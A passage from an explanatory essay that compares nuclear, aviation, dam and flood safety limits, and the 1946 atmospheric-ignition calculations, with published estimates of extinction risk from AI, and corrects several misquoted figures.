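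The proposal would keep the dose limits but remove operators' general duty to keep exposure as far below them as they reasonably can. Operators would instead have to take specified precautions, which become stricter as workers' likely doses approach the limit. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the change would remove ambiguity without lowering safety standards. The NRC expected to make the proposal final within months, and the Energy Department had already stopped using ALARA. The administration wants more nuclear power partly to supply data centres for AI.

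The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rewrite of its rules covers much more than radiation doses. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page proposal on licensing reactors. In its *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a group that promotes advanced reactors, counted eight proposals open for comment in July and August. According to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (Hale, 2026), the proposed changes to licensing and oversight would apply to existing plants as well as new ones. They would also make the rules more "risk-informed", which means relying more on estimates of how likely accidents are.

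Arguments about AI that cite American radiation rules usually compare an estimate with a fixed limit and leave out ALARA, the duty to keep reducing the risk. Dropping ALARA would bring the actual rules closer to that description. Unlike a fixed limit alone, a rule like ALARP would require an AI developer to keep improving its system even after meeting the limit.

### Per person, per site or per reactor

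The British nuclear limits cover a whole site, while the American core damage benchmark applies to each reactor. ONR's upper target for any one person's risk of death off the site is 1 in 10,000 a year from all possible accidents there, so adding a second reactor does not raise the limit. The upper target for accidents that kill a hundred people or more is 1 in 100,000 a year, also for the whole site. Under the American benchmark, a site with four reactors could have a combined core damage frequency of 4 in 10,000 a year.

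ONR also has lower targets that are each a hundred times stricter, at 1 in a million a year for the individual and 1 in 10 million a year for accidents that kill a hundred or more. They work like HSE's level for broadly acceptable risks. The two American health goals together allow a yearly risk of about 1 in 400,000, between ONR's upper and lower targets for an individual.

### The record of core damage

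A limit per reactor allows a much higher risk for the whole industry. The world has a little over 400 power reactors. If each had exactly a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage in a year, and accidents at different reactors were independent, the chance of at least one somewhere would be:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.039, or about 4 percent a year

On average, that is one accident every 25 years. Commercial power reactors have operated for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so the benchmark implies about two cases of core damage. The three major accidents damaged five cores: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011.

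Counting each reactor separately gives a rate of 1 meltdown in 4,000 reactor-years, two and a half times the benchmark of 1 in 10,000. If the true rate matched the benchmark and meltdowns were independent, the probability of five or more would be only about 1 in 20. But the Fukushima meltdowns were not independent, because the same tsunami disabled the cooling of all three reactors. Counting each accident once gives a rate of about 1 in 6,700, and the probability of three or more accidents at the benchmark rate is about 1 in 3. The record is therefore compatible with the benchmark, though it would look worse if it included damage to early and experimental reactors.

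The record for large releases is less reassuring. At a rate of 1 in 100,000 reactor-years, the expected number so far would be 0.2 and the chance of two or more would be under 2 percent, but Chernobyl and Fukushima both released large amounts of radioactive material. Fukushima may not count as an early release, since the authorities had evacuated most people nearby before the worst of the release. Chernobyl was a Soviet design without a full containment building, and the NRC would not have licensed it. American power reactors have had one major core-damage accident and no large release.

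Human behaviour has also been hard to include in risk calculations for reactors. Operators' mistakes contributed to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. In 1987 the NRC's advisory committee noted that the calculations mainly assessed a plant's design, and it recommended a separate objective for how well people run the plant. The commissioners agreed that good operation was vital to safety but thought nobody could quantify it in the same way.

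### Checking the quoted figures

Russell told The Times that an acceptable chance of a meltdown is 1 in 10 million a year. This is a thousand times stricter than the NRC's benchmark for core damage and a hundred times stricter than the industry's own target for new reactors. It matches ONR's lower target for accidents that kill a hundred people or more, but that target covers a different event and marks the point where inspectors normally stop asking for improvements. Some designers calculate core damage frequencies close to 1 in 10 million a year for recent reactors, so Russell's figure may describe what they think they can achieve. The 1 in 100 million in his statement for the AI Safety Index is ten thousand times stricter than the NRC's benchmark.

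*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, which introduced the Compton constant, gives the right number for core damage but wrongly says the United States "requires" it. Its source is the 2001 proposal that the commissioners rejected. Tegmark repeated the number in his debate with Ball and also wrongly called it a legal requirement.

The paper makes a larger mistake about aviation by presenting 1 in 100,000 per hour as a requirement for aircraft. It cites the FAA's 2023 progress report, which gives the agency's own goal of at most 0.94 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours in general aviation. Aircraft are not required to meet this goal. It also counts fatal accidents rather than deaths, and it excludes airlines.

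| Quoted figure | Who quoted it | Closest actual standard | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meltdown: 1 in 10 million a year | Russell | NRC benchmark for core damage: 1 in 10,000 a year | Actual standard 1,000 times looser |
| Loss of control of AI: 1 in 100 million a year, "in line with" reactors | Russell | The same benchmark | Actual standard 10,000 times looser |
| Meltdown: 1 in 10,000 a year | Tegmark | The same benchmark | Number correct, but not a legal limit |
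| Aircraft: 1 in 100,000 per hour | *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* | Target for all systems on a large aircraft: 1 in 10 million per flight hour | Actual standard 100 times stricter |
| Aircraft: 1 in a billion per flight hour | Koessler and colleagues | The same number, for one failure condition | Target for all systems 100 times looser |

Russell's figures make the nuclear standard look stricter than it is, while the paper co-written by Tegmark makes the aviation standard look looser than it is. These opposite errors suggest carelessness rather than a consistent attempt to exaggerate the contrast with AI.

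### What remains of the contrast

The gap shrinks most in the aviation comparison. At a constant rate, Hubinger's estimate of a ten percent chance of extinction in a decade is about 1.2 in a million per hour. That is 1,200 times the hourly limit for one failure condition, but only 12 times the target for all the aircraft's systems. The second comparison is fairer because his estimate covers every route to extinction. The hourly risk is also close to the accident rate that British regulators started from in the 1960s.

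But comparing hourly risks leaves out how long people are exposed. Someone who flies for twenty hours a year on an aircraft that just meets the systems target has a yearly risk of about 1 in 500,000 from failures of its systems. People can't avoid the risk from AI, so it applies in all 8,760 hours of the year. Hubinger's estimate implies a yearly risk of about 1 in 95, which is more than 5,000 times the passenger's.

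For nuclear power, the result depends heavily on which event one compares with extinction. The table divides two estimates of the yearly risk of extinction through AI by each of four of the nuclear standards. A value above 1 means the estimate exceeds the standard.

| Nuclear standard | Yearly limit | Hubinger's estimate (1 in 95) | Superforecasters' estimate (1 in 20,500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core damage, American benchmark | 1 in 10,000 | 105 | 0.5 |
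| Large early release, American benchmark | 1 in 100,000 | 1,050 | 5 |
| Prompt death of a neighbour, American goal | 1 in 2 million | 21,000 | 100 |
| Accident killing 100 or more, British lower target | 1 in 10 million | 105,000 | 490 |

Even with the corrected figures, Hubinger's estimate is about a hundred times the loosest of these standards. The superforecasters' estimate is within the core damage benchmark but exceeds the other three. Core damage is the least suitable comparison for extinction because it doesn't necessarily kill anyone. The American goal for the risk of a neighbour's death is more suitable because, like an extinction estimate, it concerns each person's chance of being killed by the hazard.

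The comparison also depends on how many people each event would kill. At the benchmark rate, the chance of core damage somewhere in the world is about 4 percent a year, nearly four times the yearly chance of extinction implied by Hubinger's estimate. Regulators can tolerate this because most such accidents would kill few people. Even if each one killed 10,000 people, more than twice the number of deaths a United Nations-backed report projected among those most exposed to Chernobyl's radiation, the average would be about 400 deaths a year. The same calculation for Hubinger's estimate gives about 84 million deaths a year.

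The FAA's limit for a catastrophic failure is the same for an airliner carrying fifty people as for one carrying five hundred, and the NRC's health goals do not change with the number of people living near a plant. Regulators wrote both for accidents of a limited size. To apply them to human extinction, critics of AI companies also need a rule for how much stricter the limits should become as the number of possible deaths rises.

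## Dam safety and how tolerance falls as deaths rise

Some dams stand above a few farms and others above a city, so dam safety agencies tolerate a lower chance of failure when a failure would kill more people. They draw the limit on an F-N chart, where F is the yearly frequency of failures that kill N or more people.

### Reading an F-N chart

A hypothetical dam has a 3 in 100,000 chance of failing each year. A daytime failure would kill 30 people, while a failure at night, when people are asleep and slower to escape, would kill 90. If a third of failures happen at night, the yearly chance is 2 in 100,000 for a daytime failure and 1 in 100,000 for one at night.

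Every failure of this dam kills at least 30 people, so F is 3 in 100,000 for any N up to 30. Only a night failure kills more, so F drops to 1 in 100,000 for N from 31 to 90, and to zero beyond 90. On the chart, the dam appears as a line with two downward steps.

If the limit is one thousandth divided by N, it allows a frequency of 3.3 in 100,000 at 30 deaths and 1.1 in 100,000 at 90 deaths. The dam is just below the limit at both steps, so it passes.

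An agency can also limit expected deaths, and on that measure the same dam does worse:

0.00002 × 30 + 0.00001 × 90 = 0.0015 deaths a year

The dam fails the test if the limit is 0.001 a year. It also fails on a related chart, called f-N (with a small f), which plots each dam's total chance of failure against its average number of deaths per failure. This dam averages 50 deaths per failure. The limit at 50 deaths is 2 in 100,000, and the dam's chance of failure is 3 in 100,000. *Tolerability of societal risk criteria*, an article in a hydropower journal, gives two examples of how the choice between these charts affects how a dam is judged.

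### The limits now in use

The Bureau of Reclamation's *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022) cover 360 storage dams and dikes in the western United States. Their limit has three parts:

1. For failures that would kill up to ten people, the yearly chance of failure should be below 1 in 10,000.
2. From ten to 1,000 deaths, expected deaths should be below 0.001 a year. The highest chance of failure is therefore 1 in 100,000 for a dam that would kill 100 people and 1 in a million for one that would kill 1,000.
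3. Above 1,000 deaths, the limit stays at 1 in a million.

The first part gives people basic protection, however few live below the dam. The Bureau of Reclamation points out that the average American's chance of dying in a year is about 90 times higher than 1 in 10,000. According to the Bureau, the third part sets a floor so that dams that are already very safe don't compete for funds with much riskier ones. But it adds that any dam whose failure could kill extreme numbers of people deserves extra scrutiny.

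The US Army Corps of Engineers (USACE) sets similar limits in its dam safety regulation, *ER 1110-2-1156* (2014). The maximum is 1 in 10,000 a year for both the chance of failure and the risk to the most exposed person, and 0.001 a year for expected deaths. An F-N line also limits the annual chance of N or more deaths to 0.001 divided by N, on a chart that ends at 10,000 deaths. If a failure could kill 1,000 or more people, officials must review the dam's benefits and risks even if it is below the line.

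USACE's later bulletin, *Interim Approach for Risk-Informed Designs for Dam and Levee Projects* (2022, revised August 2025), keeps the limit of 1 in 10,000 for the most exposed person. It calls for close scrutiny of any dam that could kill 1,000 or more people and has an estimated chance of failure of 1 in a million or less, because engineers' methods estimate such low probabilities poorly.

Australian regulators largely follow the Australian National Committee on Large Dams (ANCOLD), an association of people and organisations that work with dams. Its 2022 risk guidelines replaced those of 2003. The *Guidance Note on Dam Safety Management* (2024) from DEECA, Victoria's environment department, uses ANCOLD's current chart for existing dams, which also ends at 10,000 deaths. Risks above the chart's limit are unacceptable except in extraordinary circumstances. Risks below it must still pass a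 test close to Britain's ALARP rule. To allow for uncertainty, operators used to aim for about a third of the limit, but DEECA now expects them to analyse the uncertainty for each dam.

The Bureau of Reclamation's *Governance and Guidelines* (2019) traces much of the world's dam safety guidance to HSE's scheme for British industry, and finds the same 1 in 10,000 limit for individuals in Australian, British and Canadian guidance. According to Lundqvist (2022), the record of past dam failures also served as a benchmark for today's limits.

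The Netherlands, where much of the land lies below sea level, has a stricter limit for individuals. Under a law in force since 2017, by 2050 nobody living behind the main flood defences should face more than a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of dying in a flood. The defences themselves may fail more often than that, because a flood doesn't kill everyone in the area. If it would kill 1 percent of them, a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of flooding meets the limit. The law requires stronger defences where a flood could kill many people or do great economic damage. The standards for nearly all stretches of dike and dune range from 1 in 300 to 1 in 100,000 a year.

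### Teton and the dams above the line

The American guidelines grew out of the collapse of the Bureau of Reclamation's new Teton Dam in Idaho on 5 June 1976, while its reservoir was filling for the first time. Eleven people died, far fewer than engineers had reason to fear. The dam gave way shortly before noon, several hours after workers had noticed leaks, so most people downstream had time to leave.

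The Bureau of Reclamation now uses Teton as a lesson in design. Tests before construction had shown that the fractured rock under the dam would take a great deal of grout to seal. Late in the process, the designers decided to dig out much of the broken rock and fill the trenches with compacted soil. This put soil that water could wash away directly against open cracks. The trench design was new but looked like one the engineers had often used, so nobody immediately saw the danger.

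Several American dams failed in the 1970s, and the deaths and damage pushed Congress and the executive branch to act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Dam Safety Overview and the Federal Role*. Congress passed a law on the safety of the Bureau's dams in 1978. Federal guidelines in 1979 encouraged agencies to study risk analysis, which was then a new tool for dams. The Bureau did not issue its first numerical limits, an interim version, until 1997, twenty-one years after Teton Dam failed.

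Many older dams do not meet the limits, and their owners usually keep them in service while planning repairs. DEECA says that dam owners across Australia commonly bring such dams within the limits in stages. In Victoria, an operator should restrict the water level or improve monitoring within a year, and complete any temporary construction within two. A permanent upgrade can take up to about ten years, and work on all of an operator's dams can take up to about twenty. If a dam is about to fail, the operator must act at once.

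USACE requires its engineers to bring an intolerable risk down to the limit regardless of cost, except in extraordinary circumstances. The Bureau of Reclamation is more flexible. It treats a risk above the line as a stronger reason to reduce it or study it further. A dam may stay above the line if engineers make a well-founded case against further action for now. The Bureau also makes no claim about how much risk society should accept.

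Dam agencies live with risks above their own limits, but this is a weak precedent for AI companies, because an AI system that nobody has built yet is more like a new dam than an existing one. People already depend on an existing dam for water, power or flood protection, and its owner can usually cut the risk quickly by lowering the reservoir. The Bureau is stricter about new dams, which it wants comfortably below the line. It also treats many construction risks as voluntary, because builders can choose a different method, and for those risks, being below the line does not show that the precautions are sufficient.

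The exception for extraordinary circumstances would also do little to justify a ten percent chance of disaster in a decade. USACE may accept a risk above the limit because of a dam's special benefits to society. Its example is a dam that could kill many people but is very unlikely to fail and already has the best available protection. A ten percent chance is too high to fit that example.

### How steeply tolerance should fall

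The slope of an F-N line shows how much stricter the limit becomes as deaths rise. Both axes are logarithmic, so a slope of −1 means that a disaster with ten times as many deaths must be ten times less frequent, which keeps expected deaths the same. With a slope of −2, it must be a hundred times less frequent, so expected deaths must fall as disasters get larger. Dutch guidance for hazardous industrial sites long used a line with a slope of −2, equal to one thousandth divided by N squared and starting at ten deaths.

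| Deaths in one failure | Bureau of Reclamation | Slope of −1 | Slope of −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
| 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 billion |

USACE writes that society is generally more averse to one accident with many deaths than to many accidents with one or two deaths each, even if the small accidents kill more people in total. Its own F-N line doesn't reflect this aversion, because a slope of −1 gives one disaster with a thousand deaths the same weight as a thousand accidents with one death each. The flat part of the Bureau's line tolerates larger disasters more, allowing ten times as many expected deaths from accidents that kill 10,000 people as from accidents that kill 1,000.

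The Australian dam committee, ANCOLD, borrowed its interim limits of 1994 from a proposal for the nuclear industry. Those limits became steeper as the number of deaths rose. In 2003 the committee replaced them with a line with a slope of −1 that, for existing dams, became flat at 1 in 100,000 from a hundred deaths upwards.

One argument for a steeper line is that a large disaster does harm beyond the deaths. It can destroy a whole town, along with the hospitals and relatives that would otherwise help the survivors. The argument against a steeper line is that a victim loses as much in a small accident as in a large one. An agency that spends more per life to prevent large disasters has less to spend on preventing small accidents, so more people may die overall.

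### Extending the line to eight billion deaths

For extinction, N is about eight billion. Continuing the two sloping lines that far gives:

0.001 ÷ (8 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ a year, or 1 in 8 trillion

0.001 ÷ (8 × 10⁹)² ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻²³ a year

The first result is about 125 times as high as the limit of one in a quadrillion that Kent derived from nuclear waste policy. The Bureau's flat line, extended to the same number of deaths, would still allow a risk of 1 in a million. The table shows by what factor three estimates of the yearly risk of extinction from AI exceed each limit.

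| How the line continues | Expected deaths a year at the limit | Hubinger (1 in 95) | Superforecasters (1 in 20,500) | Fodor (1 in 20 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat at 1 in a million | 8,000 | 10,500 | 49 | 0.05 |
| Slope of −1 | 0.001 | 84 billion | 390 million | 400,000 |
| Slope of −2 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ | 6.7 × 10²⁰ | 3.1 × 10¹⁸ | 3.2 × 10¹⁵ |

Hubinger's estimate and the superforecasters' exceed all three limits, including the flat one, which allows the same probability for the death of everyone as for a dam failure that kills a thousand people. For estimates this high, the conclusion does not depend on how steeply the limit falls as deaths rise. Fodor's estimate is within the flat limit but far above the other two, so for someone who shares it, whether the risk is acceptable depends on which limit they use.

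The exact multiples mean very little. The charts span four powers of ten, from 1 to 10,000 deaths, and reaching eight billion requires almost six more. They don't cover the worst dam disaster on record, the 1975 failure of China's Banqiao Dam and others nearby, which killed about 26,000 people in the floods by the official count and many more by other estimates. The two sloping lines differ by a factor of ten at ten deaths and by a factor of eight billion at eight billion deaths. The Bureau of Reclamation says that the exact slope matters less than the principle that dams able to kill many people must meet a higher standard. This is reasonable for dams, where the slope changes the limit by a few powers of ten, but for extinction the limit depends almost entirely on the slope.

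The result also depends on what the limit covers. Dam agencies apply theirs to each dam or reservoir separately. An agency with 300 dams, each exactly at the limit of 0.001 expected deaths a year, would accept 0.3 expected deaths a year. Dividing that total by eight billion gives about 1 in 27 billion, which is 300 times looser than the limit for a single dam. Anyone who sets a limit for AI must also decide whether it applies to one system, one company or the whole industry. If ten companies each met a limit meant for the whole world, the combined risk could be almost ten times too high.

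### Whether F-N lines are a sound basis for decisions

Andrew Evans and Neville Verlander argue in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (1997) that F-N lines can lead to inconsistent decisions even within their normal range. A dam fails the test if even one point on its curve is slightly above the line, however safe the dam is otherwise.

The invented dam passed the F-N test with 0.0015 expected deaths a year. A second dam might have a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of bursting each year and kill 100 people if it burst at any hour. It fails the test, because the limit at 100 deaths is 1 in 100,000. Yet it is less likely to burst than the first dam and causes fewer expected deaths, 0.0011 a year. An agency that relied on the F-N line alone would reject the second dam and approve the first, which kills more people on average. A separate limit on expected deaths,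 such as USACE's, prevents this mistake because both dams exceed it.

Evans and Verlander would rather have decision-makers state how bad they consider disasters of different sizes, and then compare options by their expected harm. Someone who thinks a disaster with a thousand deaths is more than a thousand times as bad as one death can include that in the calculation. To apply this method to extinction, decision-makers would have to defend a view about how much worse extinction is than other disasters, and they cannot get that view from a line drawn for dams.

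The inconsistency arises because AI could also cause disasters much smaller than extinction, so there is more than one point to test. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert thought such disasters more likely than not by 2050, and a regulator who checked only the chance of extinction would miss them.

An F-N chart also counts only deaths, so a takeover that everyone survived would not appear on it. Dam engineers faced a much milder version of this problem in February 2017, when damage to the spillway of California's Oroville Dam forced more than 180,000 people to evacuate. The dam held, but the reconstruction cost over $1 billion. The Bureau of Reclamation has since begun to assess serious incidents that would probably kill nobody. It sets no numerical limit for them but asks its engineers to consider practicable precautions whatever the probability.

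Dam agencies do not require proof of a probability as low as 1 in 8 trillion. Where a dam failure could kill 1,000 or more people and its estimated chance is below 1 in a million, USACE examines how much confidence the estimate deserves, whether engineers have considered every way the dam could fail, and whether the dam fully complies with essential design and maintenance standards. USACE headquarters then decides on the merits.

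## What the atmospheric-ignition calculations established

Unlike dam engineers, who can study past failures, the physicists who built the first atomic bomb had no precedent when they asked whether it might set fire to the air and kill everyone on Earth, so they relied on calculation. People who write about AI risk often cite the episode and usually give the risk as three in a million. That figure almost certainly did not come from the physicists' calculations, which were much more reassuring.

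### From Teller's question to the 1946 report

In 1942 about eight physicists met at Berkeley under J. Robert Oppenheimer to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. An atomic bomb releases energy by splitting heavy nuclei, but light nuclei can also release energy by fusing if they are hot enough. The group was already considering a second weapon, later called the hydrogen bomb, that would use the heat of an atomic explosion to ignite a tank of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. One of the physicists, Edward Teller, asked whether that heat could also ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere.

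Most of what is known about how the physicists first reacted comes from later recollection. In *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Horgan published a 1991 interview with Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the bomb. Bethe remembered that Oppenheimer got "quite excited" and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Bethe worked out whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react, and found it "just incredibly unlikely". He thought Teller accepted this very quickly, and Oppenheimer accepted it when he returned.

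Compton remembered a graver conversation. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, he drove Oppenheimer to a lake in Michigan to talk in secret, and Oppenheimer told him that the air and the hydrogen in the oceans might ignite. Compton wrote in his memoir that they had decided further experiments were necessary (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*). Yet before the first bomb test, nobody measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

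The physicists kept calculating at Los Alamos, where Teller gave the problem to Emil Konopinski. Later references mention an unpublished 1943 report by the two men. Soon after the war, the laboratory's historian wrote that early calculations had shown a wide margin of safety, and that the impossibility of igniting the atmosphere was "assured by science and common sense".

Scientists exploded the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, in a test called Trinity. Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets beforehand on whether it would set the atmosphere on fire. Bethe said the danger never entered his mind that day, because he was worrying about whether a part he had helped design would work. But James Conant, a senior official on the project, wrote that the flash lasted so much longer than he expected that for a moment he thought the atmosphere had ignited.

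Documents from the following year show that the question was not quite settled. In October 1945 Teller told Fermi that there was "not the remotest possibility" of a hydrogen bomb igniting the atmosphere. He added that the risk had been greater at Trinity, because the physicists' conclusions then rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts". He was arguing for the hydrogen bomb, so he had a reason to stress how much more certain he had become. In early 1946 the physicist Percy Bridgman warned that a planned underwater test might ignite the ocean. Bridgman admitted he was no expert on nuclei, but he thought there was only a very weak argument for running "even the slightest risk" of such a disaster.

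Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out their full argument in a secret report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, in August 1946, thirteen months after the Trinity test. Nobody could have relied on the report in deciding to go ahead with the test. It probably resembles the wartime reasoning, but it is not a record of what the physicists knew in July 1945.

### How a fire in the air would have to spread

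Most of the air is nitrogen. Nitrogen nuclei repel one another because they all have a positive electric charge, so they normally fuse only if they collide very fast, which requires extremely hot air. A fire could spread only if four things happened in turn:

1. The bomb heats a region of air until nitrogen nuclei begin to fuse.
2. Each fusing pair breaks up into new nuclei, for example one of magnesium and one of helium, which fly apart with up to 17.7 million electron volts (MeV) of energy.
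3. These fragments hit other nuclei and heat the air nearby.
4. The nitrogen there becomes hot enough to fuse, and the process repeats.

Hot air also loses energy. The nuclei pass some of theirs to electrons, and the electrons give off X-rays when nuclei deflect them. Air is so transparent to these X-rays that they carry the energy away without heating the surroundings. A fire can therefore sustain itself only if fusion releases energy faster than radiation removes it. The 1946 report expresses this as a safety factor:

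safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy production

If the safety factor is above 1 at every temperature, the hot region cools and the reaction stops, however hot the bomb makes the air.

The average rate of energy production for each nitrogen nucleus is:

½ × *N* × *σv* × 17.7 MeV

Here *N* is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre and *v* is the speed at which two of them approach each other. The cross section, *σ*, is the effective target area that one nucleus presents to another. Doubling *σ* doubles the rate at which fusion produces energy and halves the safety factor.

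Nobody had measured this cross section, so the three physicists deliberately chose a high value. They assumed that two nuclei fuse whenever they touch, which gives a cross section of 2 × 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres. In one version of the calculation, they applied this assumption even to nuclei moving too slowly to overcome their repulsion. They also assumed that every reaction releases the full 17.7 MeV, although many release less, and left out several effects that would make it harder for a bomb to heat the air.

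The margin shrinks as the air gets hotter. The table combines the 1946 results with the wartime one that the laboratory's historian recorded.

| Temperature of the nuclei | In degrees Celsius | Energy lost for each unit produced | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower temperatures | Below 35 billion | Up to thousands | 1946 report |
| 3 MeV | 35 billion | 60 | Wartime |
| Just above 10 MeV | About 120 billion | 1.6 | 1946 report |

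"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" calls it "disquieting" that the smallest safety factor, 1.6, is so close to 1. But no bomb could come near the temperature at which that factor applies. Wartime physicists expected deuterium to ignite at about 400 million degrees, 1/300 of that temperature, and expected an atomic bomb to be cooler than burning deuterium.

### Why a bomb could not light it

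The bomb would also have to heat enough air. If the hot region is too small, the fragments fly out of it before they can heat other nuclei. The report's authors estimated that a helium nucleus would travel about 57 metres through such hot air before giving up its energy, so they considered a sphere of that radius. Heating it to 10 MeV would take all the energy from about 1.5 million kilograms of uranium or plutonium, with every nucleus split. At Trinity only about 1.2 kilograms split:

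1,500,000 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.25 million

Trinity therefore released less than a millionth of the energy needed to ignite the atmosphere. At most about one percent of an atomic bomb's energy could heat the air in the necessary way, so the test actually fell short by a factor of more than a hundred million.

Another effect would limit any fire started by a much larger bomb. As the hot region grows, more of the escaping X-rays collide with hot electrons and take extra energy from them. The effect is named after Compton, who had studied collisions between X-rays and electrons. According to the report's calculations, these losses would put out any fire in the air after it had spread a few hundred metres.

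The argument therefore does not depend entirely on the margin of 1.6. If nitrogen fused twice as easily as assumed, fusion at 10 MeV could have released energy faster than X-rays carried it away. But no bomb could have heated enough air to that temperature, and a larger fire would still have lost extra energy through collisions between X-rays and electrons.

The report's summary calls a chain reaction in air impossible, but its more cautious conclusion says only that it is "unreasonable to expect" that nitrogen fusion could spread. The authors conceded that "some other less simple mode of burning" might sustain itself. They also warned that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might do catastrophic damage worldwide, by shaking the ground and spreading radioactive material. Because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis, they considered further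 work "highly desirable".

Some of that work followed in the early 1950s, when Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee built a particle accelerator to measure how often nitrogen and oxygen nuclei fuse. For security reasons, the experimenters were not told directly the purpose of the measurements. They found that fusion was less likely than the 1946 report had assumed, so the safety margin was larger than the report had calculated, as Wiescher and Langanke explain.

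In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, at California's Livermore laboratory, asked what it would take to ignite the Earth. They found that it would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and oceans with about twenty times as much deuterium as they contain. The largest bomb ever exploded, the Soviet Tsar Bomba of 1961, yielded 50 megatons.

### Where three in a million came from

The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton for a magazine article in 1959, fourteen years after Trinity. She wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had turned out to be more than "approximately three in one million", and that calculation "proved the figures slightly less". Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces her account.

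The limit in Buck's account is more believable than the result, because a person can choose a limit without doing any physics. The result would need a calculation that produced a probability, and Kent found nothing in the 1946 report from which anyone could derive one. The report compares rates of energy loss and production. A safety factor of 1.6 does not give the probability that the air will ignite, just as knowing that a bridge can carry 1.6 times its load does not give the probability that it will collapse. To turn either figure into a probability, someone would have to estimate how likely the assumptions behind it are to be wrong by that much.

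Bethe rejected the figure several times, with different explanations. In 1976, after the radiation physicist Horace Dudley had repeated it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Bethe wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities" but "simply impossible". In 1991 he told Horgan that Compton had kept worrying because he had never seen Bethe's calculations or Konopinski's better ones. In 2000, when Kent asked him about the figure through another physicist, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and called it "far, far too large". Buck may have misunderstood Compton, or Compton may have invented the figure, but in either case it did not come from the physicists who did the calculations.

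The best evidence that Compton said something of the kind is that he never corrected Buck. AI Impacts notes that he lived for three more years and was still lecturing in the month before his death. Kent thinks he would surely have objected to a false report that he had gambled with the future of humanity. His argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since people often leave errors in magazine articles uncorrected. Buck also quoted Compton as saying that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run the chance of ending humanity. Taken literally, that means accepting no risk at all, which is hard to reconcile with the figure in the article.

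Even if Compton held this limit, it was probably never a rule for the project. He led the Chicago laboratory that developed reactors for making plutonium. General Leslie Groves directed the bomb project, and Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, reported to him. No known document shows that Groves or Oppenheimer agreed to stop if the risk exceeded three in a million, or any other figure.

Buck's figure of three in one million has changed as people have repeated it. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, which named the Compton constant after this episode, gives 3 × 10⁻⁵, ten times Buck's figure. Horgan gives one in three million, about a ninth of Buck's figure, apparently by reversing "three in one million". The table shows what each version would mean for the 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, and how far Hubinger's estimate of a ten percent chance of extinction exceeds each one.

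| Version | Chance | Expected deaths in 1945 | Ten percent as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buck | 3 in a million | 6,900 | 33,000 |
| *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* | 3 in 100,000 | 69,000 | 3,300 |
| Horgan | 1 in 3 million | 770 | 300,000 |

The highest and lowest versions differ by a factor of 90. Many retellings also omit that the number was Compton's limit and present it as the risk physicists had calculated. This error matters more than getting the number wrong, because it suggests that the scientists found a real chance of killing everyone and went ahead anyway. All three versions are far below ten percent, so a critic of AI companies loses little by leaving the number out.

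### Castle Bravo and the trust the calculation deserved

The same weapons programme produced Castle Bravo, a 1954 hydrogen bomb that yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8. Its designers' mistake also concerned reactions between light nuclei.

The bomb's fuel combined deuterium with two forms of lithium. The designers counted on lithium-6, which absorbs a neutron and produces tritium, another heavy form of hydrogen that fuses readily with deuterium. They expected the heavier lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium, to contribute almost nothing. But very fast neutrons can split lithium-7, producing tritium and a free neutron that can cause further reactions. The explosion produced plenty of fast neutrons, so most of the lithium-7 became fuel.

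Castle Bravo's yield was between 1.9 and 3.8 times the forecast. If the 1946 report had underestimated energy production by as much, its smallest safety factor would have fallen from 1.6 to between 0.4 and 0.9, and its claim that losses exceed production at every temperature would have been false. The wartime factor of 60, calculated at a temperature far above that of any bomb, would have fallen only to between 16 and 32. Castle Bravo released as much energy as splitting about 880 kilograms of uranium, roughly 1/1,700 of what the report estimated was needed to heat the necessary sphere of air. An error of this size would therefore have undermined one part of the argument without making ignition possible.

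The two calculations also had different aims. Castle Bravo's designers wanted the most likely yield, so leaving out a reaction made their answer too low. *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946) calculated an upper limit. It assumed that every collision between nitrogen nuclei caused fusion and released 17.7 MeV, so an overlooked way for two nitrogen nuclei to react could hardly have added to the total.

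Their method gave less protection against processes outside the model, and they missed one global effect. Wiescher and Langanke point out that neutrons from bomb tests turned nitrogen in the air into carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon. By the 1960s the tests had doubled its concentration in the atmosphere. This effect could not have set the air on fire, but it shows that a careful list of reactions in nitrogen can be incomplete.

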